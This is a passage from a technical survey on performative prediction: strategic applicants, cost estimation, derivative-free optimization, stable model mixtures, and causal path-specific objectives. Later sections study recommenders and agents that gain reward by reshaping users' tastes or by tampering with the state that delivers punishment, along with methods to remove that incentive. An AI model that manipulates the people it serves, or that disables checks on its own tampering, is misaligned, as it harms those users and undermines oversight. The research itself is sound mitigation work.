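The bank can estimate the budget b by measuring the share of applicants at the cutoff, then finding the width of the range just below the cutoff that originally held the same share. Suppose scores originally followed a standard normal distribution, the cutoff is 1, and 15% of applicants now score almost exactly 1. About 15% of a standard normal distribution lies between 0.5 and 1, so b is 0.5.

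Both estimates require the bank to know what applicants gain, the form of their costs, and the distribution of unmanipulated features. Records from before deployment can supply the distribution, at least until they become outdated. The gain and the form of their costs are assumptions.

### What a wrong cost does

Lin and Zrnic tested the cost assumption in a simulation with 5,000 people and five features. Each person's cost was proportional to the sum of the changes in their features, each raised to the power 2, 2.5 or 3, and β was 2. The learner always assumed a power of 2. Solving for the best response shows how the true changes differ:

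| Weight on a feature | Change if the power is 2 | Change if the power is 2.5 | Change if the power is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 1.10 |

If the true power is 3, quadrupling a weight only doubles the response. A learner that fits a straight line to responses at moderate weights will therefore overestimate the response to large weights and underestimate the response to small ones. As in the location-family simulation, the plug-in method's excess risk quickly approached zero when the assumed formula was right and levelled off above zero when it was wrong.

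Assuming the wrong cost can do much more damage than this. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear regression in which people change their features but their outcomes stay the same. In a version with one feature and a true coefficient of 1, a learner who assumes that changing the feature costs half the squared change chooses a coefficient of about 0.59. If the true cost is a fifth of that, the learner's squared error above unavoidable noise is about 3.2, compared with 1 for predicting zero for everyone. But the regression has no intercept, and refitting one after deployment would remove the part of the error that comes from everyone shifting by the same amount.

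### Whether people respond this way

The best-response model for yes-or-no decisions predicts that scores will pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues collect several cases where this doesn't happen. In 2003, lenders commonly used a FICO credit score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, yet the distribution of scores in a dataset from that year looks continuous. The review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews, but an earlier study found no significant jump in ratings at the rounding points.

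New York's high school exit exams did show jumps, because teachers raised students' marks to just above the pass mark while grading. The jumps disappeared after reforms in 2012 that largely ended the practice. Teachers knew the cutoff and could set marks exactly, whereas students could affect their marks only by studying. The standard model may therefore describe only people who have precise control over their features.

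The FICO example is weaker evidence than the exams, since lenders also consider other information and use different cutoffs. But a field experiment in Kenya supports the same conclusion. An app rewarded participants if it predicted that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the app's exact weights mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Those who didn't see the weights often moved in the wrong direction.

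Small changes to the standard model don't remove the problem. If changing features is harder for some people than for others, that affects who moves to the cutoff but not where they stop. If people choose only approximately the best response, some go past the cutoff but nobody falls short of it, so the gap remains. The bank's estimate of the movement budget has the same weakness, because if applicants respond unevenly, few will end up exactly at the cutoff, and the bank may estimate a budget near zero even though many of them changed their features.

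Small changes to the standard model's assumptions can also overturn its conclusions about retraining. Suppose the chance of repayment rises with an applicant's score and the bank only chooses a cutoff. If everyone best-responds, a stable cutoff exists. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no cutoff is stable if a random share of applicants, however small, never responds. Just below a high cutoff, the only applicants left are those who never respond, and many of them would repay, so the bank gains by lowering the cutoff. Once it is low, weaker applicants move up to it and the bank raises it again. In simulations with 100,000 people, the cutoff swung widely under retraining even when nearly everyone was strategic. In this setting, an operator who drops the influence term and retrains would never reach a stable point.

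A further objection to the standard model is that it increases social burden, the average amount of money or effort a qualified person must spend to be accepted. A bank that expects every applicant to use the full budget raises its cutoff to compensate, so qualified applicants have to spend more to prove they are qualified. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare all models of behaviour in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody loses when the cutoff falls. Under mild conditions, the standard model leads to the highest optimal cutoff and so to the greatest burden. They conclude that a decision-maker choosing among several plausible models shouldn't pick the one that is worst for the people it affects. This is a moral argument about which error to risk, and it would hold even if the standard model fitted as well as the others.

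### Noisy responses

Their alternative, noisy response, still assumes that people best respond, but each person acts as if the cutoff were θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. Some people fall short and others overshoot, but nobody spends more than acceptance is worth. The pile and the gap disappear, and a small change in the cutoff produces only a small change in the data. A cutoff that is at least locally stable then exists, even if some people never respond. In the simulations, more noise led to a lower optimal cutoff and a smaller burden.

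A bank could estimate σ by surveying people about how they understand the rule, and their costs by running a separate experiment. It could then calculate the distribution map without deploying anything. But the guarantee for this procedure is weak. With one feature, if the estimated variance is 10% too high, the bound allows the chosen rule to misclassify up to 32 percentage points more people than the best rule. Actual losses are probably much smaller, but the bank can't tell from the bound. Noisy response also assumes a particular distribution of errors. Jagadeesan and colleagues chose it for its mathematical properties and its general resemblance to the field evidence, and did not fit it to data on how people respond.

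### Learning the costs

The bank could try to learn the cost from how applicants respond instead of assuming it, but it can't learn a completely general cost this way. If it has deployed three models, then even with unlimited data it could learn at most where applicants with given original features moved under each one. That would reveal the cost of further change at only those three destinations and leave the cost of moving anywhere else undetermined.

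Bracale and colleagues restrict the cost to the family of Bregman divergences,

$$c(x_0,x) = \varphi(x) - \varphi(x_0) - \nabla\varphi(x_0)^{\top}(x - x_0),$$

where φ is an unknown convex function. Quadratic costs belong to this family. The best response now satisfies

$$\nabla\varphi(x) - \nabla u_\theta(x) = \nabla\varphi(x_0).$$

Because the left side depends only on features after deployment and the right side only on features before it, the bank can look for a φ that gives both sides the same distribution without knowing how each applicant's features changed. If the gain peaks at a finite point and curves downwards everywhere, data from before deployment and from a single deployed model are enough to identify the cost.

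They tested the method on real credit records with simulated responses, using 200 observations from before deployment and 200 from after. When they gave it the wrong formula for the applicants' gain, it estimated the wrong cost, but the two errors largely cancelled and the predicted responses stayed close to the truth. So a bank may be able to predict how applicants will respond without understanding why. But it couldn't use the same fit to calculate social burden, which depends on the cost itself. The predictions were also worse for models further from the deployed one, because those models moved people into regions with few observations. Having many features makes the problem harder. With ten features, halving the guaranteed error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

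All these methods treat the cost as fixed, but a classifier can change it. When American colleges stopped requiring standardized tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, therefore have a college choose this year's admission rule w by solving

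$$\min_{w}\Big\{R_0(w) + \max_{\omega\in\Omega(w)}\;\min_{w'} R_\omega(w')\Big\}.$$

R₀ is this year's loss at known costs, and Ω(w) is the set of cost changes the rule might cause. The college prepares for the worst of these changes, knowing it can choose a new rule w′ once it sees next year's costs. The table compares this approach with a rule chosen as if costs would stay the same, in simulated admissions based on test scores and extracurricular activities.

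| Average per 100 applicants | Rule that allows for changing costs | Rule that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Errors in the second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Qualified applicants who altered their features in the first year | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| All applicants who altered their features in the second year | 2.5 | 18.3 |

Errors fell mainly because the first-year rule made applications harder to alter in the second year. This is steering, because the college gained by changing its applicants' options. The rule reduced gaming, which many people would welcome, but more than twice as many qualified applicants had to alter their applications in the first year. Alhanouti and colleagues chose the link between admission weights and how hard applications are to alter later, so the large gain shows what such a link could do but isn't evidence of how strong it is. If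 the link is real, a college that estimates how much applicants can alter their applications under one rule may find that deploying the next rule changes that amount.

### Predicting responses to untried models

A behavioural model can extrapolate where a purely statistical fit cannot. With the formula x₀ + βθ, a bank that has varied only two of its nine weights can predict how people would respond to changes in the other seven. But this prediction relies on all nine features being equally easy to change.

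*Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) makes the more credible assumption that a deployed model changes the data only by changing which of a few actions people take. In this reverse-causal model, among people who take the same action, the distribution of features and outcomes is the same whichever model is deployed.

Their main example comes from the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. An employer hires workers whose test scores exceed a cutoff θ, and each worker decides whether to pay a personal cost C to become skilled. Becoming skilled is worth the wage ω multiplied by the increase in the chance of being hired:

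$$I(\theta) = \omega\,\big[P(\text{pass}\mid\text{skilled}) - P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unskilled})\big].$$

A worker invests if their cost C is no more than the incentive I(θ), so the share of skilled workers equals the share whose cost is at or below I(θ). The employer can calculate the incentive from past test scores and only has to learn how costs vary among workers.

Suppose 60% of skilled workers and 20% of unskilled workers pass under one rule. The incentive to become skilled is the difference, 40% of the wage, and 30% of workers become skilled. Under a second rule, 90% and 70% pass, the incentive is 20% of the wage, and 12% become skilled. A third rule with an incentive of 30% of the wage must then produce a skilled share between 12% and 30%, even if the employer has never used a similar rule. The method can predict the effect of such a new model because it only has to interpolate between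 incentives. For an incentive of 60%, the employer knows only that the share will be at least 30%.

With more deployments, the employer fits a curve that never falls as the incentive rises. Bracale and colleagues prove that the number of deployments needed to learn this way doesn't depend on how many parameters the hiring model has. For a reasonably smooth distribution of costs, halving the average excess risk per deployment takes about 16 times as many deployments. For a method that uses no behavioural structure, the guarantee can require about 4,000 times as many for the same reduction when the model has ten parameters. These figures ignore constants and logarithms.

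The approach also partly answers the objection that people aren't perfectly rational. Because each worker's cost is random, some distribution of costs can reproduce any pattern in which more workers invest as the incentive rises, whether or not the workers calculate anything. Even the weaker assumption that nobody spends more than acceptance is worth can help, because a bank then only needs to study people close enough to a plausible cutoff to reach it. In a one-feature setting, Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the number of observations needed is proportional to the square of that group's share. If 20% of applicants are close enough, the bank needs about 4% as many observations as it would if all of them were.

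### Gaming and improvement

The employer can work out the share of skilled workers from the test's pass rates, without observing skill directly. If 60% of skilled workers and 20% of unskilled workers pass, and 32% pass overall, then 30% must be skilled. This calculation fails if workers learn tricks for the test. Suppose only 10% are skilled, but coaching in these tricks has raised the pass rate of unskilled workers to 29%. About 32% still pass overall, and the employer still infers that 30% are skilled.

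The same problem arises with individual borrowers. Suppose that before deployment, applicants with high card balances repaid 70% of the time and those with low balances 90%. Once the bank's model rewards low balances, two high-balance applicants reduce their reported balances by the same amount. One improves by spending less and paying off the debt, which raises her chance of repayment to 90%. The other games the model by moving the debt to a lender that doesn't report it, and his chance stays at 70%. The bank records the same features for both.

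Removing the model's influence requires treating improvement and gaming differently. An influence penalty on changes in features penalizes the bank equally for both, even though in one case the model led a borrower to pay off a debt. A counterfactual target is the chance of repayment without the model, which is 70% for both borrowers. The bank must therefore subtract 20 percentage points from the chance of repayment after improvement and nothing after gaming. Its target will be 90% if it mistakes improvement for gaming, and 50% if it mistakes gaming for improvement.

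Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study how this distinction affects the best classifier. They use the same best response in both cases, but people who game keep their original outcome, while people who improve get a new one drawn to match their new features. With one feature, the best cutoff is lowest if nobody responds and highest if everyone games. If people improve, it stays within that range, because some of those who move up to the cutoff now deserve acceptance. They also prove, under their assumptions about costs and outcomes, that when people improve, a classifier designed for gaming makes no more errors than one that ignores responses. A bank that only cares about errors and can't tell whether applicants are gaming or improving therefore has some reason to assume gaming.

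Shrivastava and colleagues' method for improvement assumes that people who change their features have the same chance of a good outcome as people who already had the new ones. In a test based on home-equity credit records, it had an error rate of 22%, compared with 32.5% for a method designed for gaming. But they drew the new outcomes from the relation they had assumed, so the test can't show whether real borrowers improve. They leave causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.

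The bank could look for gaming by checking whether applicants with low balances still repay 90% of the time. If the rate among those who recently reduced their balances is 80%, half of them may have gamed the model, or all of them may have improved just before a recession. Even if the bank can rule out a recession, it can't tell from the average which borrowers gamed the model. To find out, it needs to know what each borrower did with the debt, which some have a reason to hide.

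## Methods that adapt to the effect without modelling it

A behavioural model can be wrong in ways that the data don't show, as when a bank mistakes gaming for improvement. An operator who only wants a low performative risk can avoid modelling people by using derivative-free, or zeroth-order, optimization. She deploys slightly different models, records the loss of each one on the data it produces, and moves towards those with lower loss. This works without a behavioural model because the recorded losses already include the effect of people's responses.

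### Estimating the gradient from losses

Suppose the model has d parameters. The operator picks a random direction u of length 1, deploys θ + δu for some small δ, and collects a data point z. The one-point estimate of the gradient is

$$g_1 = \frac{d}{\delta}\,\ell(z;\theta+\delta u)\,u.$$

A single estimate means little, since it lies along whichever direction she happened to pick. Over many directions, losses on opposite sides of θ cancel except for their difference, and the average approaches the gradient of the performative risk, slightly blurred by the size of the steps. The two-point estimate takes the difference directly:

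$$g_2 = \frac{d}{2\delta}\big[\ell(z_1;\theta+\delta u)-\ell(z_2;\theta-\delta u)\big]\,u,$$

where z₁ and z₂ come from separate deployments of the two models.

Suppose the coin forecaster starts at her stable forecast of 0.595 and uses steps of 0.1. Her expected loss is 0.2421 if she publishes 0.695 and 0.2508 if she publishes 0.495, which gives an estimated slope of −0.043. The true slope is about −0.042. The table shows roughly how many flips she needs for a standard error of 0.01.

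| Estimate | Step δ | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-point | 0.1 | 79,000 |
| One-point, after subtracting a baseline of 0.241 | 0.1 | 18,000 |
| Two-point | 0.1 | 18,000 |
| Two-point | 0.01 | 880,000 |

The baseline in the second row comes from Hikima and Takeda's *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024). They subtract a constant from every loss before multiplying by u. This doesn't change the average estimate, because u averages zero, but it removes most of the variance if the constant is close to the current model's risk. They score the current model on data from recent deployments to find the constant without collecting new data.

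The last row shows a problem that ordinary derivative-free optimization doesn't have. Each model needs data from its own deployment, so the noise remains when the operator compares two nearby models, and dividing by a small δ magnifies it. A large δ blurs the gradient instead. If the data didn't respond to the model, she could score both models on the same data point, which would cancel most of the noise and let her make δ as small as she liked.

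Noise also grows with the number of parameters, d. A random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient, so both formulas multiply by d. This also multiplies the noise by d, so the variance grows with d². *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (Liu, Li and Wai, 2024) proves that two-point estimates also have this problem, with variance of order d²/δ². With ten parameters, the operator therefore needs about 100 times as many observations as with one.

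### When the gradient leads to the optimum

An operator who follows the gradient stops where it is zero, which could be at a poor local minimum. If the performative risk is convex, every such point is a global minimum. A convex loss doesn't guarantee a convex performative risk, because the data also change with the model.

Miller and colleagues give conditions that are enough. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss in θ, β the most that the loss's gradient can change per unit of change in the data, and r the most that the data can move per unit of change in the model. They also assume "mixture dominance": if the operator averages two models' parameters, the data that result are no harder for any fixed model than a mixture of the two models' data. The performative risk is then convex if

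$$r \le \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

Their example of a stable point with the highest possible risk shows where this limit comes from. Every data point equals rθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, so the performative risk is (γ/2 − rβ)θ². This curve opens upwards only if r is below γ/(2β). Retraining converges to θ = 0 for any r below γ/β, so when r is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, it converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

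These conditions are sufficient for the performative risk to be convex, but not necessary. The coin meets the limit on r, which is 0.3 against a limit of 0.5, but mixture dominance fails for forecasts above 0.5. Its performative risk is still convex. In a location family, the risk can be convex no matter how strongly the data respond. But to check the limit on r, an operator has to know how strongly people respond, and these methods were meant to work without that knowledge.

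### Ruling out models without deploying them

Bandit methods search without assuming convexity. In a standard bandit problem, the learner finds out an action's reward only by taking that action. An operator likewise learns a model's performative risk only by deploying it, but Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, observe that each deployment also supplies a dataset on which she can score every other model. The only thing she doesn't know is how far the data would shift if she deployed one of those models instead.

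Let R(θ, θ′) be the expected loss of model θ′ on the data that θ produces, and let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Then

$$\big|PR(\theta') - R(\theta,\theta')\big| \le L\,r\,\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert.$$

Suppose the coin forecaster knows that the chance of heads changes by at most 0.3 per unit of forecast. She publishes 0.5 until she has estimated the chance of heads precisely, at 0.575, and then calculates the bounds for every other forecast. Any forecast below 0.35 or above 0.95 must do worse than 0.5, so she never has to publish one. If she had recorded only her average loss, the corresponding bound would not have ruled out any forecasts.

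In each round of the full method, the operator lays a grid over the surviving models, deploys the grid points, discards models that cannot be optimal, and then halves the grid spacing and the permitted error. Halving the spacing can require 2^d times as many grid points, and halving the error takes four times as many observations at each. Halving the excess risk therefore takes up to 2^(d+2) times as many observations, which matches the paper's guarantee that the excess risk falls as T^(−1/(d+2)) after T deployments. Lin and Zrnic cite a slightly faster rate for the same method, n^(−1/(d+1)) after n observations. Both rates become very slow as d grows.

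| Parameters | Extra data to halve the excess risk, at n^(−1/(d+1)) | To cut it tenfold | Extra deployments to halve it, at T^(−1/(d+2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 100 times | 8 times |
| 10 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times | 4,096 times |

The rate that Lin and Zrnic cite for the bandit method is as good as that of their plug-in method when there is one parameter, but with ten parameters the bandit method is too slow to be useful in the worst case. Typical cases may be better, because the d in the original guarantee is a "zooming dimension", which can be much lower than the number of parameters if few models are nearly optimal. The guarantee also improves as the effect gets weaker. If people don't respond at all, the data from one deployment can be used to evaluate every model, and only ordinary sampling error remains.

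The method still needs a limit on the effect. If the coin forecaster wrongly believed that r was 0.01, her first deployment would rule out 0.634, the true optimum. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions*, object that an operator can hardly know r in advance, since it depends on how the data respond across the whole range of models. They propose a tree search that splits the most promising regions without using r or L, and in their simulations it did better than the original method. But the tree search's guarantee contains both quantities, so an operator who doesn't know them can't tell how close she is to the optimum.

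### Data that settle slowly

These methods assume that the data reach their new distribution as soon as the operator deploys a model. Liu and colleagues study data that settle gradually. In their pricing simulation, each step closes 10% of the remaining gap between current and eventual demand, so the gap takes 44 steps to fall below 1% of its original size.

Liu and colleagues keep each random direction for several steps and use every observation, with more weight on later ones, rather than waiting for the data to settle and discarding everything collected in the meantime. The model also changes on a slower timescale than the perturbations, because its step size shrinks as k^(−2/3) over successive directions k while δ shrinks only as k^(−1/6). This gives the estimates time to average out before the model has moved far.

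The method needs about d²/ε³ observations to bring the expected squared gradient below a target ε, compared with d/ε² when the data don't respond to the model. Halving ε takes eight times as much data instead of four. In the pricing simulation, with five goods, the method earned more revenue than the alternatives the researchers tested.

The theoretical schedule would be far too slow for gradual changes in taste. If 95% of any change lasts from one week to the next, as in the earlier example of promoted videos, the schedule keeps the tenth direction in place for about 90 weeks. The theory also assumes that earlier models' influence on the data eventually fades. If a recommender changes some users permanently, later measurements will mix the effects of current and past models.

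### Fewer observations, but not fewer deployments

Older guarantees for one-point methods depend on the largest possible loss, often to a high power, so they don't apply when losses are unbounded. Hikima and Takeda's baseline method removed that dependence, but its guarantee requires about d^4.5/ε⁶ observations to bring the expected gradient (here not squared) below ε. The method in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (Hikima and Takeda, 2025) reduces this to d²/ε⁶ by averaging over many random directions before each update. With ten parameters, that is about 300 times fewer observations, ignoring constants. If the risk's curvature also changes smoothly, d²/ε⁵ observations are enough.

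They also compare random directions with changing one parameter at a time, which needs d³/ε⁶ observations. Random directions need fewer observations but far more deployments. With ten parameters and a target of 0.1, again ignoring constants, changing one parameter at a time takes 2,000 deployments with a million observations each. Random directions take a tenth as many observations in total, but each comes from a different model, so they require 200 million deployments.

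This is a good trade only if the operator can show different models to different users at once, and if each user responds only to the version they see. A search engine might meet both conditions, but a bank with one published lending rule couldn't. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a social media platform may gather hundreds of thousands of observations a day but release only a few dozen new models a year. At that pace, 2,000 deployments would take decades.

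*Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-Order Methods via Exponentially-Shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag, 2026) changes the distribution of the random perturbations so that the bound on the estimate's average squared size grows with d instead of d². This reduces the number of updates by a factor of d, but each update uses more observations, so the total number of observations stays about the same. The reduction matters most when each update takes a lot of computation.

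### What the estimates offer for a cut

All the derivative-free methods above are designed to lower performative risk, including by influencing the data when that helps. With enough flips, the coin forecaster would end up at 0.634 without ever estimating how the coin responds. Someone who wants to remove the incentive to influence the data shouldn't follow these gradients, but can still use the measurements.

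The gradient of performative risk is the sum of the ordinary training gradient and the influence term, so

$$\text{influence term} = \nabla PR(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

We can estimate the first quantity on the right from perturbed deployments and the second from data collected under the current model. Neither estimate requires a formula for how the data distribution changes. At the coin's stable point the ordinary gradient is zero, so the forecaster can attribute the whole measured slope of −0.043 to influence.

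She can also measure the influence term directly by scoring the current model on the data from both perturbed deployments:

$$g_{\text{inf}} = \frac{d}{2\delta}\big[\ell(z_1;\theta)-\ell(z_2;\theta)\big]\,u.$$

The same model is scored in both terms, so any difference in expected loss must come from the data. For the coin, the difference is −0.042, and estimating it with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 8,700 flips instead of 18,000.

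Liu and colleagues analyse the reverse comparison, in which the operator scores both θ + δu and θ on one data point from the perturbed deployment. They warn that this estimate of the total gradient is biased. By the same subtraction, it omits the influence term, so it approximates the ordinary gradient. In their one-parameter test, the performative optimum is 4, while the ordinary gradient vanishes at about 3.36. The biased method settled at a point where the performative risk still had a slope. Although this is a failure for an operator who wants the optimum, it is the result an operator would hope for when trying to drop the influence term.

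The direct measurement is probably most practical for checking one proposed update. The operator deploys two models, one a small step along the update and one a small step against it, and scores the current model on the data collected from each deployment. If the current model does better on the data from the first, the update is being rewarded for its influence on the data. This check takes two deployments, however many parameters the model has. It could detect the hidden reward for influence that arises when a company chooses among saved versions of a model by their error after deployment.

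The operator could also add a local penalty for models that have a large influence term, or that produce data that shift a lot under small perturbations. Subtracting the estimated influence term from each update is less useful, because it only returns the ordinary gradient, which she could have calculated from current data alone.

A model can have a large effect on its data even when the influence term is small, because the term measures only the local incentive to change the data. When the forecaster publishes 0.5, the chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.575, but the influence term is zero. Her expected loss at that forecast is 0.25 whatever the coin's bias, so she gains nothing by biasing the coin further.

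The influence term can't supply a counterfactual target either, because that requires knowing the level of the effect. It also can't separate causal paths, because it adds their contributions together.

### Reaching a stable point in few deployments

An operator who is content with a stable point has a much easier task, because she needs only the ordinary gradient, which each deployment supplies. Retraining can still fail if people respond too strongly or if decisions depend on a cutoff, as with the hospital alarm that Boeken and colleagues simulated. Suppose 80% of a group of patients will deteriorate if untreated and 20% if treated, and doctors treat them when the published risk is at least 50%. No single forecast is then stable, because any forecast of 50% or more leads to a deterioration rate of 20%, and any lower forecast leads to a rate of 80%.

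Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the operator choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have done better on the pooled data it produces. In the hospital example, publishing 49.9% for half of the patients and 50% for the rest comes within 0.0003 of this standard. Doctors treat half of the patients and half of all patients deteriorate, so the best single forecast for the pooled data is 50%.

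They prove that approximately stable mixtures always exist if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, even if small changes in the model cause abrupt changes in the data. They treat the problem as a game in which the operator chooses a mixture and a critic names a model that would have done better on the data that mixture produces. If the critic had to choose first, the operator could deploy the critic's model and match its loss. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, implies that the operator can do essentially as well when choosing first.

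To find such a mixture, the operator tracks the region of models that might still beat those she has deployed. She deploys a model near the centre of the region and measures the ordinary gradient on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, models on the uphill side can't beat the deployed model on those data, so she discards them. She repeats this until the region is small enough, then calculates how often to use each deployed model, which takes no further deployments.

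Since each deployment removes a substantial share of the region, reaching a gap of ε takes about d·log(1/ε) deployments. With ten parameters and a gap of 0.01, that is about 46, ignoring constants and smaller factors, and halving the gap adds about seven more. Earlier methods for finding stable mixtures needed a number of deployments that grew as a power of 1/ε. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy. If people respond weakly enough, a single model with the mixture's average parameters is also stable, so the operator can use it in place of the mixture.

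The convexity condition is a serious limit because it excludes most neural networks. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which every mixture stays at least 0.25 away from stability. But where the method applies, it removes the influence incentive without modelling the effect or assuming a limit on how strongly people respond, because the influence term is not part of the calculation.

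The forecast still influences the outcome, because a patient's treatment in the hospital now depends on which of two nearly identical numbers the system happened to publish. Neither number, nor the pooled rate of 50%, is close to the 80% risk that the patients face without treatment. The mixture is stable only because the comparison pools the two groups. If the hospital separated its records by published forecast, it would find that 80% of patients deteriorated after a forecast of 49.9% and 20% after one of 50%. The random choice has created the overlap needed to estimate the forecast's effect, but the hospital would have to do that analysis separately, because finding a stable mixture doesn't require it.

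## Separating the influence to be removed from the influence to be kept

The influence term adds together every way a model gains by changing its data, but a designer often wants to remove only some of them. Few designers would object if a recommender gained because its good service led people to visit more often, but many would object if it gained by reshaping people's tastes. Both effects produce more clicks, so removing the total effect would discourage good service along with manipulation.

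*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a similar reason for not treating all influence as bad. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's name for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to cause such a shift by preventing crashes.

### Delicate states and control incentives

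Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into a delicate state, such as users' tastes, and a robust state, such as their loyalty. It can be hard to write a reward for a delicate state. Ranking people's political views may be unethical, and the law may forbid a trading system from aiming at a particular market price. If the delicate state is the mechanism that delivers the reward, an agent that tampers with it may also disable the punishment for tampering.

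Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it means for an agent to have a reason to influence such a state. Suppose an agent acts optimally, and let X_a be the value that some variable X would have taken under a different action a. Now imagine that X alone takes this value while everything else follows the agent's actual action. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, some such change would alter its expected reward:

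$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X_a} \mid o\big] \neq \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid o\big],$$

where U is the total reward and o is what the agent observes before acting. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal graph allows this incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the action through X to the reward.

The definition covers only variables that the agent can affect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that an older definition would have given a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though the program has no way to do so.

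### Scoring an action with tastes held at their default

A path-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen causal paths. To calculate it, one lets the variables on those paths respond to the action and gives the others the values they would have had under a default action ā. Farquhar and colleagues turn this into a training objective. If Z is the delicate state, the score of an action a is

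$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\,\big],$$

where Z_ā is the course that Z would have taken under the default. The agent gets credit for whatever a achieves through the robust state. It gets none for changing Z, because the score uses the same Z_ā for every action.

A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives the example of a site that chooses five posts to suggest one after another. A user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on their first panda post only 40% of the time, but users who click on it start to like pandas and click on every panda post after that.

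| How the site scores its choice | Five cat posts | Five panda posts |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks it will actually get | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| Clicks with tastes held at their default | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Actual clicks minus three quarters of the true gain from changed tastes | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A site that maximizes clicks shows pandas. If tastes are held at their default, every panda post has a 40% chance of a click, so the expected total falls to 0.66 clicks and the site shows cats. In the last row, the site makes the cut by estimating the gain from changed tastes and subtracting it. The true gain is 1.34 clicks, and if the site underestimates it by a quarter, the site still shows pandas.

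### Why experiments can't settle the score

Experiments can supply the score if the action affects the robust state S and the delicate state Z separately and only once. The designer measures how S responds to the new action, how Z behaves under the default, and how the reward depends on both, then combines them:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{s,z} \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid do(s,z)\big]\; P\big(s \mid do(a)\big)\; P\big(z \mid do(\bar a)\big).$$

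This is correct as long as no unrecorded factor influences both S and Z.

After the first step, however, the robust state usually affects the delicate one. People who visit a site more often see more of its content, and their tastes change as a result. The graph then contains two paths that share a variable:

- action → visits → clicks, which the designer wants to keep
- action → visits → tastes → clicks, which the designer wants to remove

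The score requires each user's visits to take two values at once, the value they would have under the new action along the first path and the value they would have under the default along the second. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. No experiment can show the same user both recommendations and record both responses.

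Avin and colleagues prove that the problem exists by constructing two models that give the same results in every possible experiment but have different path-specific effects. The table adapts their construction to a recommender, showing whether three equal groups of users would visit often under the default recommendation and under a new one.

| Share of users | First population: default, new | Second population: default, new |
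|---|---|---|
| One third | yes, no | yes, yes |
| One third | no, yes | no, yes |
| One third | no, yes | no, no |

In both populations, a third of users visit often under the default and two thirds under the new recommendation. Suppose frequent visitors come to like the site's main topic, and the site earns 1 from each user who both visits often and likes that topic. Any experiment will show earnings of 1/3 per user under the default and 2/3 under the new recommendation.

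The score combines visits under the new recommendation with tastes under the default. In the first population, nobody has both the visit and the taste, so the score is 0. In the second it is 1/3, the same as for the default. If the new recommendation also earned 0.1 per user directly, a designer using this objective would reject it in the first population and choose it in the second, but she could not determine which population she has from any amount of experimental data.

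Experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if a recanting witness exists. A recanting witness is a variable that the action affects along a path the designer keeps, and that affects the reward along both a kept path and a removed one. If there is no such variable, experiments do identify the effect, provided no hidden factor influences two variables at once. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the criterion the same way. Farquhar and colleagues cite the theorem but reverse it, writing that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is "no" such variable. The "no" must be a slip, because they then give the robust state after one step as an example of such a variable.

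### Assumptions, simulators and bounds

A designer can still calculate the score by making an assumption about how each user would respond to both recommendations. If the new recommendation never drives away anyone who would have visited under the default, the population must be the second one, and the score is 1/3. If each user's two responses are independent, the score is 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) cites proofs that the effect remains unidentified under the more usual assumption that the chance factors affecting different variables are independent. That assumption does not specify how two values of the same variable are related when only one of them ever occurs. Even in simpler cases, studying causal paths relies on assumptions that link different counterfactual situations, and Shpitser (2012) warns in *Counterfactual Graphical Models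 for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* that such assumptions are hard to test.

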